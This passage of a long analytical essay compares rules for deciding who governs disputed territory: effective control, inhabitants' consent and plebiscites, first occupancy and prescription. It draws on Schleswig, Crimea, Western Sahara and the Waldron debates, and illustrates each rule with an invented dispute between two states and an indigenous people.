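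The ICJ also told UN members how to treat South Africa in the meantime. They must not make treaties with it when it claimed to act for Namibia, send consuls to the territory, or have economic dealings with South Africa that might entrench its authority there. But they should not ignore acts such as the registration of births, deaths and marriages, because that would only harm the inhabitants. South Africa also remained responsible for what it did in Namibia after losing its title, because the Court held that a state's liability to other states depends on physical control of the territory.

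This is a sensible compromise. A foreign court can accept a marriage certificate from an unlawful possessor without letting that possessor sell the country's minerals. But many cases fall in between. A shipping company's port fees, for example, pay for a harbour that the inhabitants need, but also help pay the officials who run it for the possessor.

The duty also makes title part of the rule again. Third parties have to ask whether the possessor acquired the place lawfully, and that often depends on who was entitled to it before, a question that the test of control had seemed to let them avoid. UN members could rely on a binding Security Council decision in the Namibian case, but Russia's veto ruled out any such decision in the Crimean case.

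Third parties could perhaps avoid asking about title by refusing to accept any change made by force. Under that rule, they would have had to keep treating Nagorno-Karabakh's separatist government as entitled to govern after Azerbaijan retook the territory by force in 2023, even though almost every other state already regarded the territory as part of Azerbaijan. Those who think Azerbaijan's case differs from Russia's are relying on a view about title.

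Something similar has happened in disputes over who governs a state. Pavlopoulos argues that since the early 1990s control has no longer been enough when an independent rival has a valid claim under the state's existing constitution. The examples include Haiti after its 1991 coup, Côte d'Ivoire, The Gambia and Yemen. Hasar still regards effective control as the general rule, except perhaps where the international community as a whole recognises someone else. If Pavlopoulos is right, third parties must interpret foreign constitutions, which can be just as controversial as judging title. In Venezuela, for example, Maduro's supporters and Guaidó's each said that their leader was the constitutional president.

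Hasar also thinks it matters what a state withholds from a government it doesn't recognise. The state may refuse to exchange ambassadors, which is optional anyway. But if it denies the government in control access to that country's property abroad, it is probably intervening unlawfully, and Hasar mentions Britain and the United States giving Guaidó control of Venezuelan assets. On this view, the Bank of England should have followed the instructions of the board in Caracas, although neither board had physical control of the gold.

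### State B's twelve years

In the invented dispute, State B governs the territory and has done so for twelve years, so it wins under a simple rule of effective control. The result is less secure if the third party adds any of the conditions that lawyers have proposed:

| Version of the test | Who qualifies |
|---|---|
| Governs today | B |
| Has governed for the last 10 years | B |
| Has governed for the last 20 years | Nobody |
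| Has governed without protest from a rival | Nobody, if A has kept protesting |
| Governs and did not acquire the territory unlawfully | B, but only if the seizure was lawful |

All five versions have neutrality of treatment, but B will prefer the first two and A the last three. If no claimant qualifies, the third party needs a second rule, and A will suggest going back to the last government that qualified, which was A.

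People C does a little better under effective control than under majority recognition. If C runs a few village councils, a charity that wants to build a school in one of those villages could treat the council as the local authority, provided it applies the test village by village. If it applies the test to the territory as a whole, it will ask B for permission.

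## Consent of the inhabitants

Under the rule of consent, a third party treats the claimant that the inhabitants prefer as the one entitled to govern them. A third party that follows effective control never has to ask them which state they would rather live under. The rule of consent would have left the Island of Palmas case to the island's 88 taxpayers, whom Max Huber did not consult when he decided it.

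The rule is appealing because the inhabitants pay the taxes and go to prison for breaking the laws, while a foreign bank that backs the wrong claimant can close its branch and leave. Following the inhabitants' wishes also doesn't presuppose either claimant's title, since they might choose either one. And a claimant that needs their support has some reason to govern them well, while a rule based on effective control only gives it a reason to be firm.

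### Votes, obedience and silence

A vote is the clearest evidence of consent, because people choose between named options. A possessor that hasn't held a vote, or expects to lose one, can instead cite habitual obedience, the fact that the inhabitants have followed its laws for years. Or it can argue that anyone who was free to leave and stayed has tacitly consented.

Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation a government could have, but thought hardly any government had it. Even the famous examples lacked general consent. In the English revolution of 1688, a majority among seven hundred people changed the succession to the throne for nearly ten million. In Athens, counting women, slaves and foreigners, less than a tenth of the people bound by a law ever voted for it.

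Hume also explains why obedience is poor evidence of consent. People obey a new ruler first from fear and later from habit. When they eventually accept him willingly, it is because they think long possession has already given him a right to rule. Their acceptance depends on believing he has that right, so it can't be the source of it. A bank that treats obedience as consent is therefore following effective control or long possession.

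Tacit consent does no better. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages can't freely leave the country. Hume compares him to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who would have to jump into the ocean to escape the captain's authority. Hume also imagines a usurper whose troops keep such good order for "ten or a dozen years" that nobody even murmurs, and he thinks it absurd to conclude that the people have consented. If the disputed territory has been quiet during State B's twelve years there, a bank may be wrong to infer the inhabitants' wishes from that, since the quiet may be due to B's police.

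Hume allows that a foreigner who settles in a country, knowing its government and laws beforehand, gives the truest tacit consent. In the invented dispute, the 250,000 people who arrived after the seizure fit this description, but theirs is the consent State A would least like to count.

Hume found consent to be rare, but it is less rare now that Norwegians (in 1905) and South Sudanese (in 2011) have voted for independence by enormous majorities. He also remarked that the choice of a new government never reaches the whole body of the people. Holding more votes doesn't solve that problem, because someone always has to decide who belongs to that body.

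### A vote can't choose its own voters

The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings wrote in 1956 that letting the people decide sounds reasonable but is in fact ridiculous, because they can't decide anything until somebody decides who the people are. Philosophers call this the boundary problem. Frederick Whelan put it more sharply in 1983, in a passage that *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (Arrhenius, 2004) quotes at length. Before people can vote on an issue, someone must decide who is entitled to vote on it. If that decision should also be democratic, it needs its own vote, and someone must first decide who votes in that one. Whelan concludes that no procedure can end this regress.

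In the invented dispute, a preliminary vote would help little. Suppose A and B agree to let the people choose between them, but disagree about whether the 400,000 displaced people may take part. They could put that question to a vote, but if everyone voted for whichever electorate would help the state they prefer, either electorate would confirm itself. Residents voting alone would exclude the displaced by 560,000 to 440,000. If the displaced voted too, they would win the right to vote by 820,000 to 580,000.

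Existing borders don't necessarily help either. Arrhenius asks who should vote on the future of Northern Ireland. An old-style unionist might say the people of the United Kingdom, while an Irish nationalist would regard that electorate as the product of an illegitimate border. Both could be dedicated democrats. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, describes a conservative response, which is to keep existing units because any replacement would be just as arbitrary. That may work for Oxford City Council, but it doesn't resolve a territorial dispute, because the claimants disagree about which units exist.

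Negotiation can sometimes end the regress of voting on who gets to vote. Under the Good Friday Agreement of 1998, Northern Ireland leaves the United Kingdom only if a majority there votes to do so. Voters approved the agreement with 71% of the vote in Northern Ireland and 94% in the Republic of Ireland. No earlier vote had established that these were the right two electorates, but most of the parties had accepted them, which gave the arrangement a good deal of neutrality by acceptance.

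### Everyone affected, or everyone subject to the law

Arrhenius thinks Whelan's regress begs the question, because a theory can identify the right voters without a prior vote. He proposes the all-affected principle, under which everyone relevantly affected by a decision should have some influence over it. Suppose the United States held a referendum on whether to test nuclear weapons in Nevada or next to the Mexican border, where the fallout would harm only Mexicans. If only Americans could vote, they would choose the border, and something would be wrong with the vote even if officials counted it honestly.

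The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in 2007 that the principle of giving a vote to everyone a decision affects would extend the vote much further than most of its supporters want. Whom a decision affects can depend on the result. Suppose a town votes on whether to dam a river. If it builds the dam, farmers downstream lose their water and should have had a vote, but if it doesn't, they lose nothing and perhaps shouldn't have had one. The town therefore can't know who should vote until the votes are counted. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. Since almost any question could come up for decision, this would give nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything.

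Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, note that a complete version of the principle must say whether it covers people who are actually, probably or only possibly affected, and whether all interests count or only significant ones. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, finds versions like Goodin's implausible and proposes a narrower one, which would include everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that the state has the legal authority and capacity to make. That version works much better for an ordinary state than for a disputed territory, where the claimants disagree about which state has legal authority.

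Miller's more basic objection is that an interest in a decision doesn't always give someone a right to help make it. Job candidates have a strong interest in an appointment, but they don't sit on the selection committee. They can demand that the committee consider them fairly, and Miller thinks people affected by another country's decisions can usually demand only fair consideration too.

The size of the electorate causes a further difficulty. Suppose State A has 30 million people, State B has 50 million, and losing the territory would affect all of them. If they all vote, the 1.4 million people who live in the territory or have left it become less than 2% of the electorate. A defender could give more weight to people with more at stake, but A and B won't agree on the weights. Arrhenius is probably right that theory and evidence, not a vote, determine whom a decision affects. But third parties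 would still have to choose a theory, and each claimant would recommend one that favoured its own supporters.

Miller prefers the all-subjected principle as a guide to who should vote, though he doesn't think it solves the whole problem. It gives a vote to everyone who must obey the resulting laws, because people whom a government can coerce need some protection against it. This excludes the 80 million people in A and B. But it also excludes the displaced, who no longer live under the territory's laws, and includes everyone who settled there after the seizure. A possessor could therefore improve its chances in the vote by driving its opponents out. Miller also notes that the principle assumes someone has already decided which area the government should rule, which is what A and B dispute.

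### Schleswig in 1920

Schleswig, on the border between Denmark and Germany, held two of the most carefully designed votes on sovereignty. Prussia and Austria had taken it from Denmark in 1864. After Germany lost the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles provided for votes in two zones. The US State Department's *Section XII.—Schleswig (Art. 109 to 114)* reproduces the terms. German troops and senior officials had to leave within ten days after the treaty took effect. An international commission then took over, with three members chosen by the main Allied powers and one each by Norway and Sweden.

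People aged 20 or over could vote if they were born in the zone, had lived there since before 1900, or had been expelled by the German authorities. The northern zone voted in February as a single block. The southern zone voted in March commune by commune, so each town or village could in principle join a different country from its neighbours. Turnout was around 90% in both zones.

| Zone | For Denmark | For Germany | Danish share |
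|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Northern | 75,431 | 25,329 | 75% |
| Southern | 12,800 | 51,724 | 20% |

Denmark received the northern zone and Germany kept the southern one, but the same votes could have produced other borders. If both zones had been counted as one block, Denmark would have won by 88,231 to 77,053 and taken everything, including the city of Flensburg, where three in four voters had chosen Germany. If both had been counted by commune, Germany would have had a claim to the town of Tønder, which lay near the southern edge of the northern zone and voted for Germany by 2,448 to 750.

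The Danish side had a large part in choosing the voting method. Larsen (2026), in *Kom hjem og stem*, records that the Danish voters' association in the region met within days of the November 1918 armistice. It settled on a southern limit for North Schleswig, a block vote there and a set of proposed voting rules. The Danish government later asked the peace conference for a block vote in the north and a vote by commune further south. This meant Denmark couldn't lose a German town in the north but could gain a Danish village in the south. Only three villages in the southern zone had Danish majorities. They were on the island of Föhr, far from the new border, and stayed German.

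The block had an administrative justification. Two other northern towns with German majorities, Aabenraa and Sønderborg, were surrounded by Danish countryside, and a strict count by commune would have made them German enclaves inside Denmark. But this was a weaker reason for including Tønder.

Denmark also showed some restraint by asking the Allies to remove a third zone from the draft treaty. This zone was further south and overwhelmingly German, but a vote by commune there could only have gained Denmark territory.

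The generous rules for former residents affected the result much less than the way officials grouped the votes. According to Grænseforeningen's *Folkeafstemningen 1920* (2020), a fact sheet from a Danish border association, about 15,000 voters travelled to the northern zone from the north and 9,000 from the south. Together they cast nearly a quarter of the votes. If all those from the north voted for Denmark and all those from the south for Germany, Denmark would have won without them by about 60,000 to 16,000, or 79% instead of 75%. In a closer contest, the rules on who could vote might have decided the outcome.

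### The Falkland Islands and Crimea

In March 2013 the people of the Falkland Islands voted by 1,513 to 3 to remain a British overseas territory. Turnout was 92%, and international observers found no serious fault with the vote.

Argentina, which claims the Falkland Islands, rejected the islanders' referendum. It says that Britain expelled the Argentine authorities in 1833 and brought in its own settlers, so the islanders are an "implanted population" whose wishes can't settle a dispute between two states. Argentina's president at the time, Cristina Fernández de Kirchner, compared the referendum to squatters voting on whether to stay in a building they had occupied. Argentina also points to a 1965 UN General Assembly resolution that asked the two governments to negotiate with the islanders' "interests" in mind but didn't mention their wishes.

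Argentina disputes whether the islanders are the right people to ask, not what they want, so no turnout or majority could answer this objection. The objection has some force soon after a conquest. If settlers could vote as soon as they arrived, a state could seize a province, fill it with its own citizens and then hold an honest election. It has much less force 180 years later, when many islanders come from families that have lived there for generations and have no other home. Argentina conquered and settled much of Patagonia after the British settled the Falklands, and it would hardly accept that Patagonians have no say in who governs them.

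Crimea's vote in March 2014 also had more ordinary defects. It took place 17 days after armed men seized the regional parliament, with Russian troops in control of the peninsula. The ballot offered a choice between joining Russia and restoring Crimea's 1992 constitution within Ukraine, so nobody could vote to leave things as they were. Stalin had deported the Crimean Tatars in 1944, and they had begun returning in large numbers only in the late 1980s. Their leaders called for a boycott of the vote.

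The organisers reported that 97% had voted to join Russia on a turnout of 83%, which would be about 80% of the electorate. A member of the Russian president's human rights council later passed on local estimates of 50–60% support on a turnout of 30–50%, which would be between 15% and 30% of the electorate. Without a credible independent count, a mapmaker can't tell which figures are nearer the truth. In a Pew survey the following month, 91% of Crimean respondents called the vote free and fair. That is some evidence that annexation was popular, although people under an occupying army may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

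A better-run referendum in Crimea would still have faced an objection about who should vote. Ukraine's constitution requires a vote of the whole country to change its borders, and Crimea had about one in twenty of Ukraine's people. A national vote would have let the rest of Ukraine block Crimea from leaving, while a vote in Crimea alone would have given the rest of Ukraine no say in losing its main naval base. As one would expect from an assembly of states, the General Assembly's later vote in favour of Ukraine's borders supported the case for a national vote.

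The date of a vote can matter as much as who votes. In December 1991, 54% of those who voted in Crimea supported Ukraine's independence. A rule of consent must therefore also define how long consent lasts and whether a later vote under occupation can cancel it.

### Western Sahara's voter list

In Western Sahara, a dispute over who could vote has prevented any vote from taking place. Spain left the colony in 1976, and Morocco now controls most of it. The Polisario Front, a movement of the native Sahrawi people, wants independence. Under a plan that accompanied a 1991 ceasefire, the United Nations was to hold a vote in which Sahrawis would choose between independence and joining Morocco.

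UN officials began with a Spanish census of 1974, which had counted about 74,000 Sahrawis. Polisario wanted to stay close to that list. Morocco wanted to add many people who had lived elsewhere in 1974 but, it said, belonged to Sahrawi tribes. By early 2000, after years of interviews, the officials had accepted about 86,000 of some 198,000 applicants. They then received more than 130,000 appeals, and the referendum never took place.

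In 2003 the UN envoy James Baker proposed that long-term residents of Western Sahara, including Moroccan settlers, also be allowed to vote on its status after a few years of self-government. Polisario eventually accepted the plan. Morocco rejected it, even though the new electorate would have been much friendlier to Morocco, because it no longer wanted to risk a vote in which independence was an option.

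In October 2025 the Security Council adopted a resolution supporting negotiations based on Morocco's proposal for self-government under Moroccan sovereignty. Eleven members voted for it, none voted against, three abstained, and Algeria, which backs Polisario, didn't take part. The resolution still refers to the self-determination of the people of Western Sahara, a principle the International Court of Justice applied to the territory in 1975. Morocco's proposal includes a referendum on the terms of self-government, but not on independence. A mapmaker who has been waiting since 1991 to follow the inhabitants' wishes still has no referendum result to use.

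### Who wins in the invented dispute

The population figures for the dispute between State A and State B give a different winner depending on who votes:

| Electorate | For A | For B | Winner |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| All present residents | 440,000 | 560,000 | B |
| Long-standing residents only | 430,000 | 320,000 | A |
| All residents and displaced people | 820,000 | 580,000 | A |

A wins in two of these electorates, but that doesn't make A's case twice as good. The bank still has to choose one electorate, and its choice can change the winner even if none of the 1.4 million people changes their mind.

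People C loses in every row because nobody can vote for it. Adding C to the ballot seems fairer but could help B. Suppose that, of the 820,000 people who prefer A to B, 300,000 would choose C over both. B then comes first with 580,000 votes, ahead of A with 520,000 and C with 300,000, even though A would beat B in a two-way vote. A runoff between A and B would correct this, but only if C's supporters were willing to vote for one of the states they had just rejected.

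### Which repairs work

Outside supervision is the least controversial way to make a plebiscite fairer. Soldiers at polling stations and invented turnout figures bias a result in ways that no theory of democracy would justify. Independent administrators, which Schleswig had and Crimea didn't, can largely prevent both. But the claimants must still trust whoever appoints the administrators. The powers that chose most of the Schleswig commission had just defeated Germany, which had to pay half the cost. Supervision also can't settle who should vote, as the UN's years of work on the voter list for Western Sahara showed.

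Giving displaced people a vote removes a serious bias, because otherwise the side that holds the territory gains by driving out its opponents. In practice, this depends on reaching the displaced. B leads by 120,000 among residents. If the displaced who vote split 95% for A and 5% for B, as the whole group does, A needs more than 133,333 of them to vote, or one in three, to overcome that lead. If B controls the registers and demands documents that people left behind when they fled, it may keep the number below that. It also becomes harder over time to define who should have a vote. Someone who fled twelve years ago has a strong claim, but it's less clear that a grandchild who has never seen the territory should help decide who governs its residents.

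A cut-off date for residence removes the reward for moving settlers in, if everyone knows the date beforehand. The rival claimants can still dispute which date to use. In Schleswig the treaty set it at 1900, which gave the vote to Germans who had arrived in the 35 years after the conquest and excluded later arrivals unless they were born there. For East Prussia, the US State Department's *Section IX.—East Prussia (Art. 94 to 98)* shows that the same treaty left the date to the commission in charge of the vote. State A would choose the day before the seizure. People C could ask for a day in 1919, before either state arrived, with votes for the descendants of those who lived there then. A cut-off also becomes less effective if the vote is delayed, because the oldest children born to the newcomers will turn 18 in about six years, and under the Schleswig rules being born in the territory would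 qualify them to vote.

Counting by district can reduce the number of people who end up under a government they voted against, which is a real benefit. But it doesn't remove bias, because someone has to draw the districts. Suppose the million residents vote in two districts and each district goes to the state that wins it. These are two ways to divide the same votes:

| District | For A | For B | Winner |
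|---|---:|---:|---|
| North | 260,000 | 140,000 | A |
| South | 180,000 | 420,000 | B |
| East | 220,000 | 280,000 | B |
| West | 220,000 | 280,000 | B |

Dividing the territory into north and south would return part of it to A, while dividing it into east and west would let B keep all of it. The residents could vote on where to draw the line, but B's supporters are in the majority and would choose the line that lets B keep everything.

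## First in time

The rule of first in time favours whichever claimant was there earliest. It avoids a problem with plebiscites, which is that somebody has to choose the voters. A possessor gains nothing under this rule by driving people out or moving settlers in, because neither changes who came first.

### What counts as being first

In the invented dispute, People C lived in the territory before either state arrived, and State A was the first state to govern it. Both can truthfully say "we were here first", so a bank has to decide what a claimant must have been the first to do. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron discusses such choices in a lecture published in the *New Zealand Journal of Public and International Law* (2003). John Locke, the seventeenth-century philosopher, thought people acquired land by cultivating it. He believed the peoples of North America were nomadic hunters and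 gatherers, and concluded that they had no title to their land. On his view, European farmers could count as first in places where other people already lived.

The bank also has to decide whether today's claimant is the same one that was first. In *Western Sahara* (1975), Mauritania argued before the International Court of Justice that much of the territory had belonged to a "Mauritanian entity" before Spain colonised it. The Court found that the tribes and emirates of the region shared a religion, a language and many customs but had no common institutions, so they had never formed a single legal entity. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had a much easier case when they left the Soviet Union in 1991, because they claimed to be restoring sovereignty they had lost only about fifty years earlier, and many people still remembered it.

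Who counts as first also depends on how far back one looks. For India, Waldron's lecture goes back past the British, the Mughals and the Indo-Aryan invasions to peoples who settled there some ten thousand years ago. Asking who came first can also be dangerous, because calling some people original inhabitants makes their neighbours outsiders, and chauvinist movements in India already make such claims.

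### From owning land to ruling it

The philosophical case for the rule comes from theories of property. Whoever takes an unowned field takes it from nobody, while anyone who comes later needs the owner's consent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick built a theory of justice on this idea, in which people are entitled to what they hold if someone first acquired it justly and every later transfer was voluntary. On this theory, C's title passed to A if A bought the territory from C in 1920, but if A took it at gunpoint, A's title has the same defect as B's.

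Even for fields, the theory needs limits. Locke said that the first taker must leave "enough, and as good" for others, and Waldron knows of no property theorist who still defends the principle without a condition like this. It's also unclear how much a first taker gets. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars comes to own the patch or the whole planet. The same question arises when an explorer lands on a beach and claims everything up to the mountains.

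Deriving a right to rule from property is even harder. The owner of a field can keep people out of it, but a company that bought every house in a town would not gain the power to tax the residents or imprison burglars. In Locke's account, people who already own land agree to form a government and bring their land under its authority when they join. The government's right to rule then comes from their consent rather than their ownership, so the bank must again ask who the people are.

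F. M. Brookfield, a New Zealand legal scholar whom Waldron quotes, offers a better argument. When a people settles an empty land, its laws come into force there without displacing anyone else's. This argument concerns authority directly, and it gives C a serious claim if C's ancestors found the territory empty. It explains less well why C should now govern residents who don't belong to C. Brookfield also thinks being first counts for little against later invaders if the first people accepted conquest as a source of authority among its own tribes.

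### First, or only earlier

Waldron's lecture distinguishes two principles that people often confuse. "First occupancy" protects those who took possession without dispossessing anyone. "Prior occupancy" protects whatever settled order exists when newcomers arrive, however it came about.

The Chatham Islands, east of New Zealand, show the difference. The Moriori had lived there for centuries when a Māori group from the mainland, Ngāti Mutunga, invaded in 1835, killed or enslaved them and occupied their land. Britain annexed the islands in 1842. First occupancy favours the Moriori. Prior occupancy, applied mechanically to the British arrival, would favour Ngāti Mutunga, who had been in control for seven years. (Waldron treats the principle as one that can be outweighed, and says that slavery demands redress however long it has lasted.)

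Waldron thinks this leaves defenders of indigenous claims with a dilemma. Prior occupancy implies that the European colonisers were wrong to overthrow a working order in the nineteenth century, but it now protects the order they established. First occupancy could support giving land or authority back, but claimants must show that their ancestors didn't take the land by force. In New Zealand, that means examining centuries of wars between Māori tribes.

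A bank that adopted prior occupancy as a general rule would have accepted Māori authority in 1839 and would accept the New Zealand government's today. This amounts to accepting whoever has effective control, but only after a delay, and the bank would still have to decide how long an order must last before it counts as settled.

### Can an injustice be overtaken by events?

Since 1992 Waldron has also defended the supersession thesis, that an arrangement can be unjust when someone imposes it and become just later because circumstances have changed. Waldron (2004), in *Settlement, Return, and the Supersession Thesis*, gives the example of several groups living on a plain, each with its own waterhole. One group forces its way into a neighbour's waterhole out of greed, which is unjust because it already has enough water. Then a drought dries up every waterhole nearby except the neighbour's. The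 neighbours would now have to share their water even with people who had never invaded, so the invaders' use of it is no longer unjust.

In a harder version, the invaders could have reached other water if they had stayed at home, but now they can't. Waldron says their small children must still be allowed to drink, since the children did nothing wrong. He thinks something similar has happened in New Zealand, where the population is about twenty times what it was in 1840 and millions of people of European descent have no other country to go to. Apologies and some compensation may still be due, but in his view justice doesn't require returning the land and the power to govern it to whoever held them in 1840.

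The example supports a narrower conclusion than a possessor needs. The invaders' thirst gives them a right to drink from the waterhole, but not to run it. Similarly, B's settlers might acquire a right to stay in the territory while A or C governed it. It is also hard to show that circumstances have changed enough. Patton argues in *Historic Injustice and the Possibility of Supersession* that Waldron shows only that supersession is possible, and doubts that Australia meets the conditions. Waldron thought that the Israeli settlements in the occupied territories, which he considered unjust, did not meet them in 2004. One reason was that every settlement was within a day's walk of a state that would take the settlers back. B's 250,000 newcomers are probably in a similar position if B is next door.

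The usual objection is that supersession rewards wrongdoers who hold out long enough. Waldron replies that time alone changes nothing, and that changed circumstances may make the injustice worse. (The summary of Sanderson's article in Turtle Talk's *Douglas Sanderson’s “Against Supercession”* (2011) also attributes to Waldron the claim that entitlements fade over time.) He holds that an unjust seizure should still be stopped or reversed at once, and that this is more urgent because the seizure might later become just. He also argues that denying people what justice now requires, in order to deter future wrongdoers, would be like hanging an innocent man to frighten criminals.

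That last reply works better for a judge than for a bank. A judge deciding whether children may drink shouldn't use the children to deter the next invasion. But a bank that refuses to treat B's government as entitled isn't punishing a child, and it can still accept a child's birth certificate. Waldron notes that his reply assumes justice isn't something people can adjust to make the whole system work better. People can adjust a tie-breaking rule for that purpose, so its effect on future invaders is a good reason for or against it.

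The objection is also stronger because a possessor can cause some of the changes that are supposed to matter. Waldron thinks that people's attachment to land may strengthen their claim to it, and that the attachment of those who lost it may weaken as they build lives elsewhere. B could therefore weaken the claim of 400,000 displaced people by keeping them out long enough for their attachment to fade.

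Harrison (2021), in *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, argues that changed circumstances can end a duty to return what was taken without ending the duty to make reparation. B could then owe A or C compensation even if it kept the territory. Christie's more basic objection, in *Supersession of Indigenous Understandings of Justice and Morals*, is that people who argue for supersession start from their own norms. The waterhole story does treat land as a resource to be shared according to need. If C believes that newcomers may drink only under C's law, it won't accept that a drought changes who has authority, so the argument isn't neutral between C and the two states.

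### Land that belonged to no one

Lawyers have had to decide who counts as first, a question philosophers can leave open. A state could once acquire territory by occupying it, but only if the land was *terra nullius*, meaning it belonged to no one. The answer therefore depended on how *terra nullius* was defined. If the definition included inhabited land, a European state could be first in a place where people had lived for thousands of years.

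In 1974 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Western Sahara had been *terra nullius* when Spain began colonising it in 1884. The Court answered unanimously that it had not. The inhabitants were largely nomadic, but they were organised in tribes under chiefs who could represent them. States of the period generally acquired such territories by agreement with local rulers, and Spain itself had relied on agreements with the chiefs. According to Mabo Native Title's *International Court of Justice in its Advisory Opinion on Western Sahara*, lawyers regard the opinion as an authoritative rejection of the idea that land occupied by indigenous peoples could be legally empty.

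Morocco claimed to have possessed Western Sahara since time immemorial, and cited events going back to the Arab conquest of North Africa in the seventh century. The International Court of Justice gave more weight to direct evidence from around 1884. It found that some of the tribes had owed allegiance to the Sultan of Morocco, and that others had rights in land that linked the territory to Mauritania. It held that neither tie amounted to sovereignty or affected the inhabitants' right to decide their own future.

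The old, broad idea of *terra nullius* plainly favoured colonisers. The Court's narrower version is easier to defend, because refusing to treat inhabited land as empty doesn't assume that any particular claimant is right. But this version protects peoples with "a social and political organization", and outsiders have to judge whether a people has one. The Court also declined to say whether the agreements with the chiefs were valid, though if a state can acquire title through a chief's signature, it matters a great deal whether the chief knew what he was signing.

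A court can reject *terra nullius* without restoring anyone's authority. In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), the High Court of Australia held that Indigenous people could still have rights to their traditional land, but that no Australian court could question the Crown's acquisition of sovereignty. Being first gave the Meriam people of the Murray Islands a right to their land, but not a right to govern it independently of Australia.

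### The critical date

Courts often fix a critical date, as Max Huber did in the Island of Palmas case, and ignore what the claimants did after it to strengthen their claims. They do this to keep claimants from manufacturing evidence, a reason that doesn't presuppose that either side has title, but the date usually favours whoever was governing at the time.

Claimants argue about the cutoff date for evidence. In 1953 the International Court of Justice awarded Britain the Minquiers and Ecrehos, two groups of islets near Jersey that France also claimed. France had proposed a cutoff of 1839, which would have excluded more than a century of British administration. Britain had proposed 1950, when the two states agreed to go to court. The Court found that the dispute had arisen in the 1880s, when France first claimed sovereignty over the islets, but it also considered later acts that weren't attempts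 to improve a party's legal position.

The easiest date to defend is the one on which the dispute began, because neither side can change it afterwards. But that date depends on which dispute the court considers. A's dispute with B began twelve years ago, when A was governing the territory. C's dispute with A may have begun in 1920, when C was living there without A or B. A court that heard only from the two states, A and B, would have no reason to choose the earlier date.

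### Borders frozen at independence

*Uti possidetis* (Latin for "as you possess") is a principle that turns colonial boundaries into international borders when colonies become independent. It began in Spanish America, and African states adopted a similar principle in 1964, when they promised to respect the borders they had inherited. A chamber of the International Court of Justice (1986) applied it to a dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali, both former French colonies. The chamber said the principle "stops the clock, but does not put back the hands", meaning that it fixes borders as they stood at independence and doesn't reopen how the colonial power got the land. The principle also puts legal title above effective possession, so neither state could gain land by administering villages on the other's side of the line.

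The two states disagreed about which date should fix their border. Burkina Faso chose the days in 1960 when each became independent, and Mali chose dates in early 1959, when France had last exercised its power to organise the colonies' administration. This made no difference, because both accepted that the border hadn't moved in between. A larger gap would have mattered. France created Upper Volta, the future Burkina Faso, in 1919, abolished it in 1932, divided its land among three neighbouring colonies and restored it in 1947. If the colonies had become independent in 1940, Upper Volta would not have been one of them.

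The chamber defended *uti possidetis* as a way to stop new states from fighting over their borders. This is a good reason that doesn't favour Mali over Burkina Faso. Most African governments had also accepted the principle, which gave it some neutrality by acceptance. Morocco and Somalia, which both claimed land beyond their inherited borders, objected, and peoples divided by the borders hadn't agreed to it either. The chamber admitted that the principle seems to conflict with self-determination, but replied that African states had chosen stability to protect what they had gained through independence. The principle can be neutral between the states that inherited the borders while favouring all of them over a people that wants different borders.

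### How possession becomes title

Prescription is the process by which long possession becomes title. In the International Court of Justice's *Kasikili/Sedudu Island* (1999), Namibia used it to claim an island in the Chobe River, on its border with Botswana. Namibia listed four conditions, and Botswana accepted them. The possessor must act as a sovereign, its possession must be peaceful and uninterrupted, it must be public, and it must last for a certain time. Neither the list nor the judgment included a minimum period. The Court didn't decide the status of prescription in international law, because it found that Namibia hadn't met the conditions it had listed.

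Namibia relied mainly on the Masubia, a people from its side of the river who had farmed the island since before colonial administration began there. The Court found that the Masubia had used the island seasonally, for farming, and had not exercised authority on behalf of any state. It added that the authorities on the Botswana side hadn't acquiesced, because they had refused to accept South Africa's claim to the island in the late 1940s, when South Africa administered Namibia. The Masubia may well have been the first to use the island, but this didn't help Namibia's claim.

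There are good reasons for prescription. Documents disappear, witnesses die, and people build houses expecting the border to stay where it is. These reasons all favour the possessor, whether or not the possessor was entitled at the start. Once the required period has passed, a former invader has a title that can be used, as the older one, against the next invader. As Waldron observes, a title gained by prescription in one century can't easily defeat a title gained the same way in the next.

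Because possession must be peaceful, the losing side can protect itself to some extent by protesting. This helps a state with a foreign ministry more than a people whose protests no government is obliged to answer.

### Who was first in the invented dispute

State A governed the territory for about 94 years before B seized it, and B has held it for twelve. The last three rows of the table assume that protests don't interrupt prescription:

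| Version of the rule | Who is entitled |
|---|---|
| First to live there | C |
| First of the two states to govern | A |
| Title after 10 years of possession | B |
| Title after 50 years of possession | A |
| Title after 100 years of possession | C |

With a ten-year period, B gained title two years ago, but if State D seized the territory tomorrow, it would gain title ten years later. With a fifty-year period, A gained title in 1970 and B must wait another 38 years. With a hundred-year period, A was about six years short when it lost the territory, so neither A nor B has displaced C's older claim.

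A will object that it has protested every year since the seizure, so B's possession has never been peaceful and B can't win under any of these periods. If the bank accepts this objection, it also has to ask whether C protested in 1920 and whether anyone recorded it.

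## Refusing to act, and holding the thing in custody

A bank that finds none of these rules convincing can refuse to apply any of them. It opens no account for State A or State B, pays neither, and says nothing about who should govern the territory. People who abstain usually think they have stayed neutral. Critics reply that abstention favours the possessor, which already has what it wants and only needs others not to interfere.

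### Does doing nothing favour the possessor?

The critics' argument goes roughly like this:

1. The possessor keeps gaining from the disputed thing unless someone acts.
2. The third party could act to stop it.
3. So if the third party refuses to act, the possessor ends up better off, and its rival worse off, than if the third party had acted.
4. So the third party takes the possessor's side.

The first two premises are often true. B collects taxes every month that it governs, and under some versions of prescription every month also brings it closer to a title.

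The step from 3 to 4 is doubtful. Statement 3 compares refusing with helping the rival, but the third party could also have helped the possessor. Suppose A has a 20% chance of regaining territory from B if a neighbouring country stays out, a 60% chance if the neighbour helps A, and a 5% chance if it helps B. Staying out lowers A's chance by 40 percentage points compared with helping A, but raises it by 15 compared with helping B. By the critics' reasoning, the neighbour has therefore sided with both A and B by staying out.

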